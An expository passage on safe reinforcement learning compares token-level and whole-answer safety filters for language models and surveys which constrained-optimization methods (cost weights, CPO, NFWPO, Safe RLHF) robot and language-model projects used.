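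In a language model, a safety layer would correct one token at a time, but whether an answer is harmful often depends on the whole answer. The same sentence about a poison may appear in a first-aid guide or in instructions for a crime, and no single token breaks a rule. Tokens also have no natural order or distance, so the layer cannot replace a forbidden token with the nearest allowed one.

A filter could instead forecast the cost of the finished answer from the text so far, much as the cooling agent forecasts temperatures. Early in an answer the forecast is uncertain, because harmless and harmful answers may begin the same way. By the time it is reliable, the model may already have written the harmful part. A filter that wrongly blocks one harmless token in 1,000, independently each time, will also interfere with 39 per cent of harmless 500-token answers. Checking the complete answer before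 the user sees it avoids most of these difficulties, but the user has to wait for the whole text.

### Which methods the projects used

Cost weights, whether fixed, learned or produced by a barrier, are the most common choice in the robot and language-model projects. They suit both fields because training takes place away from the people or machines that a violation could harm. The cooling agent, which learned on a live plant, used a filter instead.

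CPO is rare in these projects, partly because it needs a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues left out CPO, PCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian for that reason. In tests by Kim and colleagues, CPO's time per update grew in proportion to the number of limits, while the barrier method's hardly changed. With one or two limits, an exact formula removes much of CPO's disadvantage, so computation is mainly a problem for robots with many limits.

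None of the projects described here used a Frank–Wolfe mixture or NFWPO. This does not show that anyone tried these methods and rejected them. A robotics team that needs one predictable controller has little reason to store a mixture. NFWPO handles limits on single actions, whereas Safe RLHF limits an average over whole answers.
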